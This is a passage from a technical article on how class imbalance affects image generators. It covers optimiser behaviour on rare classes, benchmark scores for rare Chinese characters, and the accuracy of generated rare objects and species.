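| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

For the piano and submarine, removing 14,850 pictures of the common object while keeping the same 150 pictures of the rare one raised success from 20 to 56 percent. Using five times as much data at the same ratio made no clear difference. Each row covers 25 captions, so the change from 16 to 20 percent is one caption and the fall from 28 to 20 percent is two. The gains from balancing are nine and eleven captions, which are unlikely to be luck, though two pairs are a small basis for generalising.

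The test is confounded because every model trained for the same number of steps. Each rare picture came up about 50 times as often in the balanced set of 300 images as in the set of 15,150. The model may have improved because it trained more on the rare pictures, not because fewer common ones competed for its weights. Training on the 15,150 images for fifty times as long would help to separate these explanations. For the volcano and twins, balancing increased training on the rare pictures only about fivefold, yet success rose by slightly more, so extra training may not be the whole explanation. The test also measures whether a model can combine two things, which is harder than drawing a rare one alone.

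A small simulation in the same paper removes some of these complications. The researchers trained a tiny network to generate points in two labelled clusters on a plane, using 10,000 training points. When the ratio was 99 to 1, the points it generated for the rare cluster shifted towards the common one, even though the network received the label. The rare cluster still had about 100 training points, which is plenty to locate it, so scarcity is unlikely to have caused the shift. However, a network this small has less capacity to treat the clusters separately than a large image model does.

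Class-balanced resampling raises a rare class's share by showing its images more often, without discarding any common images. When Qin and colleagues tried it on CIFAR100-LT, FID rose from 7.38 to 10.50 and a diversity score fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Memorisation may be the reason. In the worm example, if every class had an equal share of the 150,000 steps, each worm picture would come up 38,400 times instead of 1,770, and each apple picture only 384 times. The worm class would gain influence over the weights, but the network would have far more opportunity to memorise its five pictures. Both scores pool all hundred classes, so they don't show whether the generated worms got worse.

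Evidence from outside image generation is weaker. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports an experiment with generators that produce tables of financial records. The researchers cut the majority class down to the size of the minority, retrained the generators and judged the output by how well a classifier trained on it performed. Most generators improved modestly, and those that had already done well gained least. Each result comes from a single training run. The classifier also benefits from balanced training data, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the generators.

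These results suggest that the number of training images in a class and the class's share of the training set probably both matter. A small number alone was enough to make the balanced CIFAR-10 model copy its training images. The piano and submarine results show that a small share is also harmful when the number is fixed. The evidence linking copying to small numbers and feature borrowing to small shares is weaker, because it depends mostly on the bottleneck plots.

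### What the optimiser changes

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, partly determines how much a small share slows learning. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a class with a small share produces small steps. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

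A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class, and a few tokens are far more common than the rest. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tracked the loss separately for common and rare tokens. The model made little or no progress on rare tokens when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches, but it made progress on common and rare tokens alike when trained with Adam.

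A toy problem shows how this happens. Give each class k a single weight w_k of its own and a loss of ½w_k², so that the best value is zero. With class shares b_k and a step size α, gradient descent gives

w_k after t steps = (1 − α · b_k)^t · w_k at the start

The step size can't go much above 1 divided by the largest share, or training becomes unstable on the most common class. With the shares of apples and worms, that step size solves apples in one step, while the weight for worms shrinks by 1 percent per step and takes about 460 steps to lose 99 percent of its value. Kunstner and colleagues compare this with sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The share b_k then no longer affects the speed, so all classes improve at the same rate.

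They also proved a version of this for a simple classifier in which all examples of a class are identical. In the limit of very small steps, the loss of class k under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(b_k · t), so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on how common the class is.

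Kunstner and colleagues found that the gap between common and rare classes remained even when they computed the gradient from the whole dataset at every step, so that no class was ever absent. This suggests that the slow progress on worms is not due only to their absence from sixteen out of seventeen batches. In one of these experiments, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to the ten digits of MNIST, by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam made progress on both halves.

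Imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues constructed unbalanced datasets that gradient descent fitted quickly, by making the examples so different that learning one had no effect on the rest. The slowdown depends on examples needing different values for the same weights.

This work can't fully explain the failures of image generators, because Qin et al. and Rodriguez et al. both trained with Adam. Adam probably fails to solve their problem because it rescales the gradient for each weight separately. In a language model's output layer, each token has its own weights, so Adam can enlarge the steps for a rare token without affecting the others. Most weights in a U-Net serve every class, so Adam rescales their combined gradient, and worms still contribute only 0.046 percent of the examples behind it.

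A model can fit rare examples faster without learning the class. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured training loss, and they warn that a low training loss on a class with few examples may mean overfitting. Their small GPT-2 showed a similar pattern on text held back from training, but language models usually train on their data only a few times, while the diffusion model trained on each worm 1,770 times.

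Later studies examine Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update similar in size in every direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tested models on facts that ranged from common to very rare. With Muon, models did well on rare groups after 2,000 steps and were close to their best after 5,000, while Adam left a lasting gap between common and rare groups. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), small language models trained on children's stories improved faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD on both frequent and rare tokens in held-back text. A possible reason is that the loss curves less sharply with Muon, since high curvature generally forces an optimiser to take smaller steps. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) measured this curvature during training on artificial text. From the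 lowest imbalance to the highest, it rose from 1.63 to 2.38 with Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 with Muon.

Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, extended the theory to rare groups that nobody has labelled. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part, and bounded the minority's influence, which is roughly proportional to its share, by a number ψ. Early in training, the optimiser reduces the majority's loss regardless of what the minority contains. Their upper limit on the length of this phase grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent and as 1/ψ for idealised versions of Adam and Muon. If ψ becomes 100 times smaller, the limit grows 10,000-fold for gradient descent and 100-fold for the other two. Lezane and colleagues point out that because these are upper limits, they don't prove that Adam is faster on any particular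 problem.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. When they trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the loss on the rarest 5 percent of tokens rose throughout training with SGD. With Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, it rose at first and then fell. They also trained image classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 with most of the cars removed. Over the first 30 iterations, average accuracy on cars was 86 percent with SGD, 92 percent with AdamW and 96 percent with Muon. After 40 iterations, accuracy had reached 99 percent on both cars and the other classes, so in this test the optimiser mainly affected how quickly the models learned the rare class. A diffusion model can't simply be trained until it learns its slow classes, because by then it may have started to copy training examples from the others.

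## How well do image generators write rare Chinese characters?

Most of the experiments so far trained small models on datasets that researchers had thinned out by hand. Written Chinese offers a naturally long-tailed test for large text-to-image models. Each character is a class, there are thousands of them, and linguists have counted how often each one occurs. A generated character is also easier to judge than a generated truck, because a literate reader can tell from one image whether it shows the requested character, without reference images or a score such as FID.

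*DiffCJK* (Tian, 2024) shows that character frequencies in classical Chinese, modern Chinese and modern Japanese follow a power law, meaning that a character's frequency is inversely proportional to a fixed power of its rank. If the power were 1, the 3,000th most common character would occur one three-thousandth as often as the most common one. Version 15.1 of Unicode, the character-encoding standard, includes 97,680 Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, but only a small fraction occur often enough for a model to learn them well. Tian argues that this limits text-to-image models because they have to memorise the shape of each character. In his examples, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney v6, two leading generators at the time, produced convincing scenes containing characters that don't exist.

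China's Ministry of Education publishes a shorter list of 8,105 standard characters in three tiers. The first tier has 3,500 common characters, the second has 3,000 less common ones, and the third has 1,605 rare ones.

### The ChineseWord test

In August 2025, the team behind Qwen-Image, an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, turned this list into a test called ChineseWord. Each prompt asks for an image containing a single character, and each tier's score is the percentage of its characters that the model writes correctly (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). In December 2025, the delivery company Meituan ran its own version of the test for the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), which introduced a competing model.

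| Model | Tested by | First tier | Second tier | Third tier | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 97.29 | 40.53 | 6.48 | 58.30 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | Alibaba | 68.37 | 15.97 | 3.55 | 36.14 |
| Seedream 3.0 (ByteDance) | Alibaba | 53.48 | 26.23 | 1.25 | 33.05 |
| Qwen-Image | Meituan | 92.5 | 37.1 | 6.1 | 56.6 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | Meituan | 94.8 | 41.2 | 2.3 | 58.5 |
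| HunyuanImage-3.0 (Tencent) | Meituan | 83.5 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 49.3 |
| LongCat-Image | Meituan | 98.7 | 90.8 | 70.3 | 90.7 |

Alibaba reported that Qwen-Image wrote nearly all of the common characters (the first tier) but only about 104 of the 1,605 rare ones (the third tier). Every other model except LongCat-Image scored below 5 percent on the third tier. Seedream 3.0 was worse than GPT Image 1 at first-tier characters but better at second-tier ones, because it lost half of its accuracy between the two tiers while GPT Image 1 lost three quarters.

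Qwen-Image appears twice, and Meituan's scores for it are lower in every tier. The 4.8-point gap in the first tier is too large to be chance, which would typically account for about half a point with 3,500 characters. The two companies used different prompts. Alibaba wrote several templates, while Meituan describes a standard one, such as a request for the character on a blackboard in purple Song, a common printed style. They also seem to have used different graders. Alibaba's report doesn't name one, but according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Meituan switched from a multimodal language model to PP-OCRv5, a text-recognition program, because multimodal models often fail to recognise rare characters. PP-OCRv5's own recognition errors can't explain most of the third-tier failures, since it accepted 70 percent of LongCat-Image's characters in that tier.

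Rare characters may also be harder to draw. If they have more strokes on average, the drop from tier to tier reflects complexity as well as rarity. The CIFAR10-LT curves have the same problem. LongCat-Image is the same general type of model and can draw most of these characters, which suggests that complexity matters less than rarity.

### Three averages from the same scores

Since each character is a class, the average in which every character counts equally is a macro average, the mean of the class scores. For Qwen-Image in Meituan's test, it is

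(3,500 × 92.5 + 3,000 × 37.1 + 1,605 × 6.1) / 8,105 = 54.9

Meituan reports 56.6. A plain mean of the three tier scores would be 45.2, so Meituan didn't use that either. The earlier calculation gives 56.6 for Seedream 4.0, 48.5 for HunyuanImage-3.0 and 90.2 for LongCat-Image, all lower than the reported figures. No fixed set of weights for the tiers reproduces all four reported figures, and Meituan gives no formula. The overall scores may come from a different run, or some characters may have had more prompts than others. The discrepancy is never more than 2 points and doesn't change the ranking. Alibaba's overall scores match the macro average to the second decimal place for all three models it tested.

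Neither figure says how often a reader would see a mistake, because people use common characters far more. Suppose that 99 of every 100 characters in running text belong to the first tier and the remaining one belongs to the second. The use-weighted average for Qwen-Image is then

0.99 × 92.5 + 0.01 × 37.1 = 91.9

If the remaining character came from the third tier, the result would be 91.6. So the same model scores about 45 percent if every tier counts equally, 55 percent if every character does, and 92 percent if every use does.

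The figure of 99 in 100 is an assumption, but even a first-tier share of 95 percent would give a use-weighted average close to 90. Each tier's real share of web text could be calculated from *FineFreq* (Xu, 2025), which gives the count of every character in a large collection of web text, including 946.7 billion characters from pages in Mandarin. The calculation would add up the counts for each tier after removing the Latin letters, punctuation and emoji that Xu deliberately kept. Other kinds of text, such as lists of names or classical poems, would have different shares.

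Under the 99 percent assumption, the average first-tier character occurs about 130 times as often as the average character in the other two tiers, which is close to the hundredfold imbalance of CIFAR100-LT. A passage of 1,000 characters would contain about ten from outside the first tier. If accuracy on single characters carried over to whole passages, Qwen-Image would get between six and nine of those ten wrong, along with about 74 of the 990 common ones. Most of its mistakes would be in common characters, even though it gets most of the rare ones wrong. Weighted by use, LongCat-Image would score 98.6, only 7 points above Qwen-Image, but it leads by 64 points on the third tier, which matters most to people whose names contain those characters.

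Tests that use only common characters similarly don't show the difference. In another benchmark, GlyphDraw2, Meituan had the models write random combinations drawn from 2,000 frequent characters. LongCat-Image scored 0.92, Seedream 4.0 0.91, Qwen-Image 0.87 and HunyuanImage-3.0 0.85.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen-Image

Both companies knew about the long tail and tried to correct it. Alibaba collected billions of captioned images and added synthetic ones, which make up about 5 percent of the total. Ordinary software, not another AI model, made the synthetic images by rendering text in a font, so the characters were correct by construction.

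The software produced three kinds of image. The simplest showed paragraphs from large text collections on plain backgrounds. The second kind showed text on paper or wooden boards in realistic scenes, with captions from a language model that can read images. The third kind showed layouts, which the software made by replacing the placeholder text in templates such as slides and interface mock-ups.

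The model trained first on images without text, then on images with text, working up to whole paragraphs. Image width rose in stages from 256 to 1,328 pixels. Alibaba also split the data into English, Chinese, other languages and images without text to balance them, and in the last stage it resampled the images containing text to counter the long tail of token frequencies. After pre-training, human annotators picked the best and worst of several images for the same prompt, and Alibaba trained the model further to favour the preferred ones. The report describes no reward for writing legible text.

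Two details may have limited how much the rendered text helped with rare characters. Paragraphs from ordinary text collections follow the same power law as the rest of the language, so rendering more of them adds mostly common characters. Alibaba also discarded any paragraph containing a character the software couldn't render, for example because the font lacked it. Fonts are most likely to lack rare characters, so this rule would remove the paragraphs most useful for learning them. Alibaba doesn't report how many times each character appeared in training, so readers can't check how much either detail mattered.

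### How Meituan trained LongCat-Image

Meituan trained LongCat-Image on 1.2 billion samples. The company used the program SynthDoG to render more than 10 million text images on simple surfaces such as paper, glass and blackboards, in many fonts and colours. The text came from classical literature, which probably contains more of the characters that are rare in modern writing.

During pre-training, Meituan measured the model's accuracy on each character and showed it characters with high error rates more often. Once the model had learned a character, Meituan used fewer rendered examples of it and more real photographs. Unlike class-balanced resampling, which depends on the size of each class, this method depends on the model's accuracy. The rendered images made the model's pictures less harmonious overall, so Meituan removed all of them from the last stage of pre-training.

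LongCat-Image also splits any text inside quotation marks into single characters before encoding it. A text-to-image system passes the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns it into numbers for the image generator. The encoder normally receives tokens rather than single characters, and frequent strings get their own token, so a common word of two or three characters can arrive as one token. The image generator then has to memorise which characters that token contains and what each looks like. Splitting the text lets the model connect the same input to the same shape each time a character appears, whatever the word. Meituan states that this made training on text faster and more data-efficient. It also avoids the extra computation and memory that a second encoder specialised in letter shapes would need.

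A later stage of fine-tuning used real photographs of text again. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which several other models provided rewards for the images the model generated. One of these reward models checked whether a text recogniser could read the result.

### Data or size?

Among these three models, the smaller ones scored higher on the third tier. LongCat-Image, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), scored 70.3 percent. Qwen-Image, with 20 billion, scored 6.1 percent, and HunyuanImage-3.0, which has 80 billion but uses only some of them at a time, scored 4.1 percent. Comparing models from three companies is not a controlled experiment, but LongCat-Image's score shows that 6 billion parameters are enough to store most of the characters on the list. The larger models' failures on rare characters are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of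 capacity.

Differences in text encoders and image compression also look like weak explanations for LongCat-Image's lead over Qwen-Image. Both models use the same 7-billion-parameter text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, though the way LongCat-Image splits quoted text may help it. Image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and poor compression could blur fine strokes, but LongCat-Image uses the compressor from an older model, FLUX.1. In Alibaba's tests on images full of text, Qwen-Image's compressor reproduced the images more accurately, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.6 decibels against 32.7 for FLUX.1's.

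That leaves the training data, the character-level encoding and the text-recognition reward, and Meituan doesn't isolate the effect of any of them on rare characters. The data seems the most likely main cause. Ten million images would give each of the 8,105 characters more than 1,200 examples if each image held one character and Meituan had spread them evenly. Rendering produces new, correct examples of a rare class in different fonts and colours, so it raises both the number of distinct examples and their share of the data, whereas resampling only repeats existing images. The encoding may have contributed less to this score because a prompt for one character has no multi-character words to split, but it could still have helped the model learn characters from longer texts during training.

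The test also suits LongCat-Image's training. Meituan's sample prompt asks for a character on a blackboard, and the rendered training images included blackboards. The report lists about 3,000 common Chinese characters and over 5,000 rare ones, roughly the total on the official list, so the training may have targeted the same characters as the test. The result is good evidence that a large model can learn rare classes when its developers supply examples of them, but we can infer little from it about the tens of thousands of characters outside the list.

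A model that writes single characters well may still make mistakes in sentences. Meituan acknowledges that LongCat-Image becomes noticeably less reliable when it writes several characters in a row, and blames a shortage of real images containing text.

### Rewards for legible characters

*Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) reports a more controlled test, though not on rare characters specifically. It compares versions of Qwen-Image after reinforcement learning with different rewards. On a benchmark of long Chinese texts, the original model scored 0.920, and the version trained with a reward based only on text recognition scored 0.967.

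The reward compares what a text recogniser reads in the image with what the prompt requested. Leaving aside a rule that gives full marks when the requested text appears inside a longer string, it is

reward = 1 − (number of edits needed to correct the text / length of the text)

For a single character, the reward is 1 if the recogniser reads it correctly and 0 if not. This creates a difficulty for characters that the model never gets right. The training method, called GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and scores each one against the others:

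advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every image in the group is wrong, every reward is 0 and so is its difference from the mean, which gives the model no information about which image came closest. Qwen-Image fails on more than 90% of third-tier characters, so this kind of reward might teach it little about many of them. This follows from the formula, but nobody has reported testing it tier by tier.

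Xie and colleagues give partial credit instead. Most Chinese characters consist of smaller components in a fixed arrangement. For example, 明, meaning "bright", is the component for sun (日) to the left of the one for moon (月), so three symbols describe it: left-right, sun, moon. They trained a recogniser to read such descriptions directly from an image and scored the match as

component reward = 2C / (D + P)

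Here D is the number of symbols in the description of the requested text, P is the number the recogniser reads in the image, and C is the number that match. If a model draws a sun next to an eye (目), two of the three symbols match, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Ordinary text recognition would give 0. The final reward averages the two kinds of reward.

The recogniser could also fail on rare characters. If trained on natural text, it could learn to identify a malformed shape as a frequent character and output that character's usual components instead of the ones in the image. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues trained it on a million rendered images in which all the covered characters were about equally common and appeared in random order.

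Qwen-Image scored 0.972 on the long texts with the combined reward and 0.974 with TextPecker, an earlier reward that detects malformed characters. On a separate measure of whether the characters had the right structure, it scored 0.975 with the combined reward and 0.969 with TextPecker, while the original model scored 0.924. The gains over plain text recognition are small, perhaps because ordinary long texts contain few rare characters. Scores for each tier would be a better test, since partial credit should help most with characters that the model almost never completes.

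### Newer models

Reports from 2026 mostly score models on long passages, where common characters dominate. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares recent models on long Chinese texts of this kind, with scores ranging from 0.949 (Google's Nano Banana 2.0) to 0.987 (Seedream 4.5). A model could reach those scores while failing on nearly every third-tier character.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) covers the successor to the model whose report introduced ChineseWord, but it gives examples instead of ChineseWord scores. In one, several models had to add a 40-character poem with a number of rare characters to a picture, and Alibaba says only its own model got the characters, line order and layout right. Alibaba chose the examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds. The report also describes a new way of dealing with rare classes. When an automatic system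 attributes a failure to missing knowledge, it searches the training data to check whether that kind of image is scarce, then gathers or generates more of it for the next round of training.

The tier scores from December 2025 are therefore a year old, and today's best models may write rare characters much better. Human checks suggest that image generators still make mistakes in Chinese text in general. For *TextVerifier* (2026), a study of automatic graders, annotators examined 7,358 characters from 308 generated images and confirmed that 642 characters, or 8.7 percent, were wrong. These figures aren't split by rarity either.

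### Supplying the shape

Another approach removes the need to memorise characters. Tian's 2024 model receives a picture of the requested character in a standard font and redraws it in another style, such as brush calligraphy. The network gets this picture alongside the noisy image at every denoising step. It can therefore get a rare character's shape from the picture, and only has to learn how a style changes strokes, which it can do from common characters. The calligraphy fonts in its training data had only about 7,000 to 9,000 characters each, but Tian shows examples of rare characters outside the training set that native speakers would recognise. The model could also redraw Tangut, an extinct script inspired by Chinese that was not in its training data.

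*Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to text inside larger pictures. Its model, PixText, repairs badly written text in an existing image, using a rendered picture of the correct characters as a guide. PixText was trained mainly on Chinese and English, but in the paper's examples it also follows the shapes of characters from other scripts. Both demonstrations use selected examples rather than measuring accuracy by tier. Both methods also need a font that contains the character.

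## How well do image generators draw rare objects, species and named characters?

Linguists have counted how often each Chinese character occurs, but nobody has a similar list for everything that can appear in a picture. To find out whether a text-to-image model draws ocarinas (small clay flutes) badly because they are rare, for example, researchers first have to estimate how many pictures of ocarinas were in its training data.

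### Counting a class in a web-scale dataset

The simplest way to estimate how often a class appears in training data is to count words in captions. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues did this for LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They removed punctuation from the captions, then counted each word and each pair of neighbouring words. For each class, they added the counts for its name and synonyms, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder often represents synonyms similarly.

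A caption can mention things that the picture doesn't show. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) therefore searched both captions and images for 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. If a concept's name had several words, they looked for captions containing all of them. They searched the images with RAM++, a network that tags pictures from a list of concepts, and accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7. A concept's frequency was the number of image–caption pairs in which both searches found it.

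Both searches make mistakes. The caption search ignores word order, so "a snake on a vine" would count as a match for the vine snake, a species on the list. It also can't distinguish between the meanings of words such as "watch", "bear" and "bridge". The strict threshold for image tags avoids false matches but misses some real ones.

Captions also often don't match their images. In LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B, the caption and image had no concept in common in 5 percent of pairs. In YFCC-15M, which uses captions written by Flickr users, the figure was 36 percent. When Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand, they found mismatches in 7 percent of the LAION-400M pairs and 40.5 percent of the YFCC-15M pairs.

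A count of zero is especially unreliable. Udandarao and colleagues also tested CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can classify images. The largest one trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 60.4 percent of images of concepts with a count of zero and 58.9 percent of those with a count of 1 to 10. Some of the concepts with a count of zero were probably in the training data under another name or in pictures that the tagger missed.

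### Stable Diffusion's rare classes

Samuel and colleagues ranked the thousand object classes of ImageNet by their frequency in LAION-2B. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images of each class and checked them with a classifier trained on balanced data. They also tested the model on classes from two collections of wildlife photographs, CUB (200 kinds of bird) and iNaturalist, with a separate classifier for each. The table gives the percentage of generated images that the classifier assigned to the requested class, with the number of classes in brackets.

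| Test classes | Over 1 million mentions | 10,000 to 1 million | Under 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.1 (235) | 94.5 (509) | 52.2 (256) |
| CUB | – | 88.2 (22) | 52.0 (178) |
| iNaturalist | – | 79.6 (7) | 26.9 (7,070) |

About a quarter of the ImageNet classes were rare by this definition, and the classifier recognised about half of their images. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points between the first two groups but by 42 points between the second and third.

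The ImageNet classifier is right on 88.2 percent of real test photographs, so it was more accurate on the generated images of common classes than on real ones. The generated images probably show typical examples in plain view. This accuracy measures fidelity but not diversity, so a model that drew the same typical pay phone every time could score 100 percent.

The classes also differ in ways other than rarity. Rare iNaturalist species did much worse than rare ImageNet objects, although both had fewer than 10,000 mentions. The species may have been rarer within that range, but they are also harder for both the generator and the classifier to tell apart. The iNaturalist classifier correctly identifies 83.8 percent of real photographs, so its mistakes explain only a small part of the failures.

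### Searching the starting noise

Many of the classes called rare here had thousands of captions, while the worm class in CIFAR100-LT had five images. Samuel and colleagues were puzzled that several thousand examples weren't enough for a model to learn what an object looks like.

One explanation is that training on the common classes overwrote what the network had learned about the rare ones. Samuel and colleagues also hypothesized that training on a common class lets the network turn almost any starting noise into a correct image. With a rare class, training covers fewer combinations of noise and image, so the network can produce the class only from small regions of the noise space. A random start will often miss those regions.

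Their method, SeedSelect, searches for a better start using a few reference photographs of the class, typically three to five. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the initial noise, by gradient descent, to reduce

loss = λ · semantic loss + (1 − λ) · appearance loss

The semantic loss is the distance between the generated image's CLIP features and the average features of the reference photographs. The appearance loss is the mean squared difference between the compressed versions of the generated image and the photographs. With λ = 0.9, the semantic loss has most of the weight. Finding one starting noise took between one and four minutes on a fast graphics processor. Reusing one good starting noise for many images cut this to a second or two per image, after a few minutes of preparation for each class.

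SeedSelect raised the accuracy of generated images of rare classes, as measured by classifiers, from 52.2 to 76.1 percent for ImageNet, from 52.0 to 80.9 for CUB and from 26.9 to 68.8 for iNaturalist. Fine-tuning the network on real photographs of the classes gave 61.4, 60.9 and 34.1 percent. For 30 rare ImageNet classes, human raters also preferred SeedSelect's image 69 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 16 percent, and otherwise chose neither.

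These results show that the unchanged network can draw many rare classes when a search chooses its starting noise, but they are weaker evidence for the hypothesis about noise. The search adjusts all of the thousands of numbers in the starting noise to make the output resemble real photographs, so it could be putting information about the class into the noise instead of finding a region where the network already draws the class correctly. However, SeedSelect still gave poor images for extremely rare concepts, with only a few examples in LAION-2B. If the photographs supplied all the information about a class, the number of examples in LAION-2B should have mattered less.

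A more direct test would use only random starts. An average accuracy of 52 percent could mean that each rare class succeeds from about half of all starts, as the hypothesis suggests, or that half the classes always succeed and the other half always fail. For classes that nearly always fail, researchers could generate thousands of images to see whether any random start works.

### Frequency and quality across 24 models

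Udandarao and colleagues looked for a general relationship between frequency and performance. For text-to-image models, they counted concepts in LAION-Aesthetics, another large web collection, and compared the counts with scores for 24 models on eight sets of prompts. The relationship was roughly log-linear:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b, to the score. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore raises the score as much as going from 100,000 to a million, which takes a thousand times as many new examples.

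The main score in this comparison was an automatic rating of how attractive an image looks. A beautiful picture of the wrong bird can get a high rating, so the result is weak evidence about whether models draw rare things correctly. Udandarao and colleagues also used human ratings from an earlier benchmark, but the trends in those ratings were inconsistent.

They therefore ran their own small test, in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a headshot of each of 360 public figures whose names ranged from rare to common in the captions. Six volunteers compared the headshots with real photographs and answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether each was accurate. The scores again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the name's frequency in the captions. The test is small, but it is better evidence than the attractiveness ratings, partly because one person's face is about as hard to draw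 as another's. *PoGDiff* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on unbalanced collections of portraits draw the less photographed people inaccurately.

A new test set called "Let It Wag!" contains 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the letter opener and the tropical kingbird. Three image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, often failed to draw them correctly. Some drew the wrong bird for a chuck-will's-widow, or something unrelated for an ocarina.

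Udandarao and colleagues compared generated images of the 25 rarest concepts with images of 25 frequent ones. For each generated image, they found the most similar real photograph in a mixed collection and checked whether that photograph showed the same concept. The success rate was lower for rare concepts than for frequent ones, by 13 points with Stable Diffusion XL, 11 with Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 with Dreamlike Photoreal. They report only these differences, so it isn't clear whether Stable Diffusion XL did worse than the other models on rare concepts or just better on frequent ones.

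These results don't prove that rarity causes the failures. "Let It Wag!" contains many bird species, aircraft variants and dog breeds, which would be easy to confuse even if they were common. Udandarao and colleagues checked other explanations by removing training images that closely resembled the test images and by using an entirely synthetic training set. The relationship held in both checks, but the checks used CLIP models, not image generators. Proof would require training the same generator with different numbers of pictures of one concept, which takes a lot of compute at this scale. The best substitute is the controlled experiments on CIFAR, which show that removing some of a class's training images makes the generated images of that class worse.

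The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Samuel and colleagues found a plateau followed by a steep drop, not a steady decline. Their measure can't exceed 100 percent, which flattens the curve for common classes, while an attractiveness score has no such limit in practice. The two results are therefore compatible, but a developer can't use either to reliably estimate how many pictures a rare class needs.

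### Pictures without names

A class can also be common in the training images but rare in their captions. Developers increasingly replace web captions with longer ones written by an AI model, which describe the picture in more detail but often leave out names. A gardener might caption a photograph "foxglove", while the model might describe tall stems with purple, bell-shaped flowers. A generator trained on captions like the model's could learn to draw foxgloves from a description but not from the name.

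The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* says that machine-written captions often lack the names of plants and cartoon characters, and that Alibaba's captioning model couldn't identify every character. Alibaba therefore trained Qwen-Image on original captions, machine-written captions and captions that combined the two. The original captions also helped the model handle short prompts.

Two other steps could still have removed names. Alibaba used CLIP-style models to discard original captions that didn't seem to match their images. Udandarao and colleagues found that such models are worse at recognising rare concepts, so the filter may reject a correct caption because it contains a rare name. Later in training, Alibaba added more pictures of cartoon characters and celebrities, with machine-written captions that emphasised faces, expressions and clothing. The report doesn't say whether those captions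 included the characters' names.

Lost names also affect frequency estimates. If a developer rewrote the web captions before training, counting names in the original captions would overstate how often they appeared in the training data. Counting only images would miss the lost names.

### Species

*TaxaAdapter* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, two openly available models from 2024, on 1,103 iNaturalist species, one from each family. A classifier assigned only 1.86 percent of Stable Diffusion's images and 1.78 percent of FLUX's to the right species. With five guesses, both figures rose to just over 4 percent. On another set of 500 species, the one-guess figures were 11.00 percent for Stable Diffusion and 12.44 percent for FLUX.

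The images mostly looked realistic, so the failure is easy to miss unless the viewer knows the species. The paper attributes the failure to scientific names, which give an ordinary text encoder little information about appearance. The name *Merops persicus*, for example, identifies a bird without describing its beak or wing pattern. Adding detailed descriptions of each species to the prompts improved the images, but they were still not as good as those from the paper's own method.

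That method adds an adapter, a small trainable module, to the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adapter takes its input from BioCLIP, a network trained to match photographs of organisms with their names and classification. Accuracy rose from 1.24 to 61.36 percent on the 1,103 species, and reached 61.98 percent on the 500. These scores show that the classifier can recognise species in generated images, so classifier error doesn't explain most of the other models' failures.

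The adapter had an advantage over FLUX.1-dev because it trained on the same kind of nature photographs as the classifier. But fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on such photographs left its species accuracy almost unchanged, at 1.81 percent, even though its images became more like real wildlife photographs (its FID fell from 74.14 to 49.72).

The percentages depend heavily on the test. Samuel and colleagues reported 26.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on rare iNaturalist species, while *TaxaAdapter* reports 1.24 percent for version 1.5. The two studies used different prompts, species and classifiers, so comparing their scores can't show whether the models have improved.

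Neither study provides much evidence about the very rarest species. *TreeAdapter* (2026) used FishNet, a collection of fish photographs in which 41 percent of the species had one training image and 88 percent had five or fewer. The study first excluded every species with only one photograph, because each species needed one for training and another for testing.

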